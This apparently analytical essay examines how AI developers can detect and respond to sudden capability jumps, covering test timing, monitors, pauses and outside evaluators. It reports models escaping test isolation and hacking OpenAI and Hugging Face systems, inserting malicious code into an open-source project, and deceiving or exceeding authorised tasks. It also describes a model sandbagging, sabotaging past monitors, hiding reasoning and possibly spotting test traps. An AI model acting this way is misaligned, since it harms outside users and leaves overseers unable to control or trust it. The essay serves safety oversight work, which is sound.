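| End of training | Dangerous abilities, alignment, resistance to misuse | Weeks | Attacks on outside systems during a test |
| Internal deployment | Behaviour in real work, effect on research speed | Weeks to months | Sabotage, theft of data, hidden flaws in the next model |
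| Public release | Uses and failures that nobody tested for | Months | Misuse by customers, and misbehaviour on a larger scale |

Small trials can badly understate a gain that grows with scale, but researchers can use them to write a forecast and compare it with the large run's loss. If the forecast included no gain, the model would reach the final loss it predicted after about a fifth of the run or somewhat later. The main danger at this point is theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, lists encrypted checkpoints among the company's new protections.

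Reinforcement learning changes the danger because the model may now run code. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In research work, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At 50 tokens a second, one copy could write another 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for a few commands, and a thousand copies could write 1.75 million. Because someone must first give the order, this protection is little help against a problem nobody has noticed.

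In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could catch a jump that pretraining loss does not show, provided the company repeats its tests during the run.

The full tests at the end of training take longer. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

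Companies often use their strongest model internally well before they release it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had already deployed its November model internally. It scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best public Claude, a lead equal to about three months of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Employees may give such a model access to the company's code and have it help build its successor. Using the model for real work can reveal problems that tests missed, but by then it already has the access it needs to do harm.

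Public release can also happen in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Fewer people can then exploit anything the tests have missed. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

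### The condition for absorbing a jump

A company can absorb a jump in two ways. Its safeguards may already be good enough for the stronger model, in which case nobody needs to notice the jump. Otherwise, the company has to discover the jump and respond before the model gains access that matters, meaning access with which it could do serious harm:

day of discovery + days needed to respond ≤ day of access

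Suppose pretraining takes 100 days and reinforcement learning another 30. On day 30, researchers notice that the loss has already fallen to the level they forecast for day 100, a jump their small trials missed completely. They spend the next 45 days strengthening the monitors and the isolation of the training environments. These safeguards are ready 25 days before reinforcement learning starts and the model first runs any code.

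Suppose pretraining goes as planned and the jump comes from a new kind of reinforcement learning, so the company can't predict it from the pretraining loss. Training ends on day 130, and the company lets its engineers use the model at once while the full tests run. The results arrive on day 144 and show that the model completes a 50-step intrusion about half the time, when the company had expected less than one time in ten. Building better monitors takes another 21 days. The tests worked and the company reacted promptly, but the model still had access to the company's code for 35 days before the monitors were ready on day 165.

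Keeping the model from the engineers until day 165 would have been enough. Testing a checkpoint on day 110 would have made the wait much shorter. With a week for results and 21 days for the monitors, the company would have been ready on day 138, only eight days after training ended. (This assumes that enough of the jump is visible by day 110, and that the training environments hold the model until the end of the run.)

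Encryption keeps out thieves about equally well whatever the model can do, but a monitor may fail if a jump makes the model much stronger than the monitor. In experiments described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model worked on a hidden second task while another reviewed its actions, and the monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company could use the same set-up to test whether its monitoring would still work after a jump. If a monitor several steps weaker than the current model still reliably catches it working on a hidden task, the company has some reason to expect today's best monitor to work on a model several steps ahead.

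### The July 2026 break-in

A test can itself give a model access that matters. In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of its models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, although nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

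OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But a company that leaves those safeguards on during a test may underestimate what the model can do without them. If it turns them off, only the test's isolation protects everyone else, and the company does not yet know how capable the model is. It should therefore design the isolation for the most capable model it could plausibly have, even if it expects a much weaker one.

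Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape during internal tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose users had no part in the test.

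### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the July break-in, was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws. It was the first model the company placed at its critical level, meaning it can attack many well-protected systems with the right tools and without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards, then released it on 3 September.

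One of those safeguards was training the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests using prompts meant to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to detect misuse and watches high-risk accounts more closely.

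OpenAI discovered the ability and strengthened its safeguards before the public release, so it met the condition for absorbing a jump at that stage. It is less clear that it did so for internal use. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements, which suggests that some of them had started before adequate protections were in place.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

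The check worked, since OpenAI caught the problem before release. The case also shows the risk of relying on evidence from an earlier model. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date on 1 September, and less than four weeks later news came that its successor had failed. Outsiders don't know how the two models' training differed, so the case does not show that greater ability caused the problem. Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily keep a model out of internal use. OpenAI has a separate alignment evaluation for that, introduced with GPT-6 Astra, which a model must pass before employees can use it.

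### Why a jump weakens the tests

A large jump can take a model straight to the maximum score on a benchmark, which then can't measure further progress. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built another benchmark from 20 more recent flaws.

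*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some upper limit. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed at fewer than about 14 percent of similar tasks. If it passes all 20, the developer can't set a useful upper limit. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, which would take longer to exhaust, but nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, so a model's failure to solve one may not be very reassuring.

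METR had reached a similar point with its measurements of time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is five and a half times the estimate, or about two and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the model could have been about ten months ahead of the estimate.

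By November METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in the title of its update that the capabilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Cotra notes that the human completion times used for comparison are more often guesses for the longest tasks.

Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still reveal the limits of a model that has mastered the coding tests. But people have to grade the work, which takes longer than an automatic check, and they may struggle to judge work better than their own.

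#### Old evidence about safeguards

A safeguard that worked on one model may work less well on the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed. These results show that Astra can do this when asked, but are much weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted.

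Algorithmic breakthroughs also make good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very difficult tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised some of the tests as traps.

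In a second experiment, a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary work is harder to recognise as a test than a trap is, so this is better evidence of a real improvement. But misbehaviour only halved here, while it disappeared completely in the traps. That difference would be expected if Astra sometimes recognised a trap, but it is weak evidence because the two experiments measured different kinds of behaviour. If the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, they may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's.

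### Waiting periods, delays and pauses

Several companies took measures in 2026 to give tests and safeguards more time. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five elements for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

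Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day cooling-off period as a first step. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait that long before using it to research more capable models.

A 14-day wait before internal use delays research only slightly when the new model is only slightly better, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would make their work 10 percent faster, they do as much in 14 days with the old one as they would in 12.7 days with the new one, so the company loses 1.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the company loses seven days. The wait therefore delays research most after a large jump, which is also when the company most needs the wait and has the strongest reason to cut it short.

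Two weeks may also be too short. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the critical level to concluding that it had. In the earlier example of a company that fails to absorb a jump, a 14-day wait would end the day the results arrived, with three weeks of work on the monitors still to do. A fixed wait is enough only if the company extends it after a bad result. Anthropic's wait also begins after training and covers only capabilities research, so it would not prevent an escape during training or harm from other internal work.

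Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

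Such preparation helps even if nobody detects the next jump, provided the new safeguards are strong enough for it. But Anthropic has to choose the safeguards before it knows how capable the model will be. The delay may also make a later step larger, and Anthropic can keep using its strongest existing model in the meantime. Lifland considers such measures far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

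OpenAI paused some of its model development in response to the July break-in. Seetharaman, a journalist, reported on 1 September that the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks. OpenAI describes a narrower pause, covering certain frontier training runs, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, so the pause was mostly over when it made news in September, although OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments. Pausing until specific protections are ready suits the condition for absorbing a jump better than pausing for a set number of days.

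### Embedded outside evaluators

A company that discovers a jump has commercial reasons to interpret the evidence favourably. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, ideally with access similar to an employee's. They could examine a new model before the company uses it widely, instead of waiting for its release.

Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure workplace, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

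METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of an evaluator's evidence may stay secret. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from accelerating other developers. This conflict between openness and confidentiality would be particularly hard to resolve after an algorithmic breakthrough, because the details that would let outsiders judge the size of the jump might also let a rival copy the breakthrough.

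Evaluators can help detect a jump sooner, but the company still decides whether to stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month. (At 1 percent a month, the risk over a year would be about 11 percent.) The group calls this its best guess at the ideal system, but says it would take more preparation and might be hard to carry out well. Existing tests are far too imprecise to establish such a figure, so assessors would have to rely heavily on judgement.

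### Competitive pressure

The main objection to all these measures is that a cautious company may fall behind a less cautious one. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

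In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. By November, Anthropic was delaying too. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's effort to lead the field encourages others to race as well.

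On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Agreement may be hard to reach, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find this out.

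Competition is a weaker excuse for limiting tests after a jump than during ordinary progress, because the jump may have given the company a lead. In the example of a planned doubling that becomes a tenfold step, the step is five times larger than planned. If methods improve 3× a year and available compute grows 2.5× a year, that extra factor of five equals nearly ten months of progress. The company could spend six weeks on extra tests and still be well ahead of its plan.

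But if the method came from a public paper, rivals may be making the same jump, and the company can't see their internal models. An evaluator with access to several companies could help. METR has studied non-public evidence at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. If both companies agreed, it could confirm that each was keeping to a waiting period, without revealing either company's methods.
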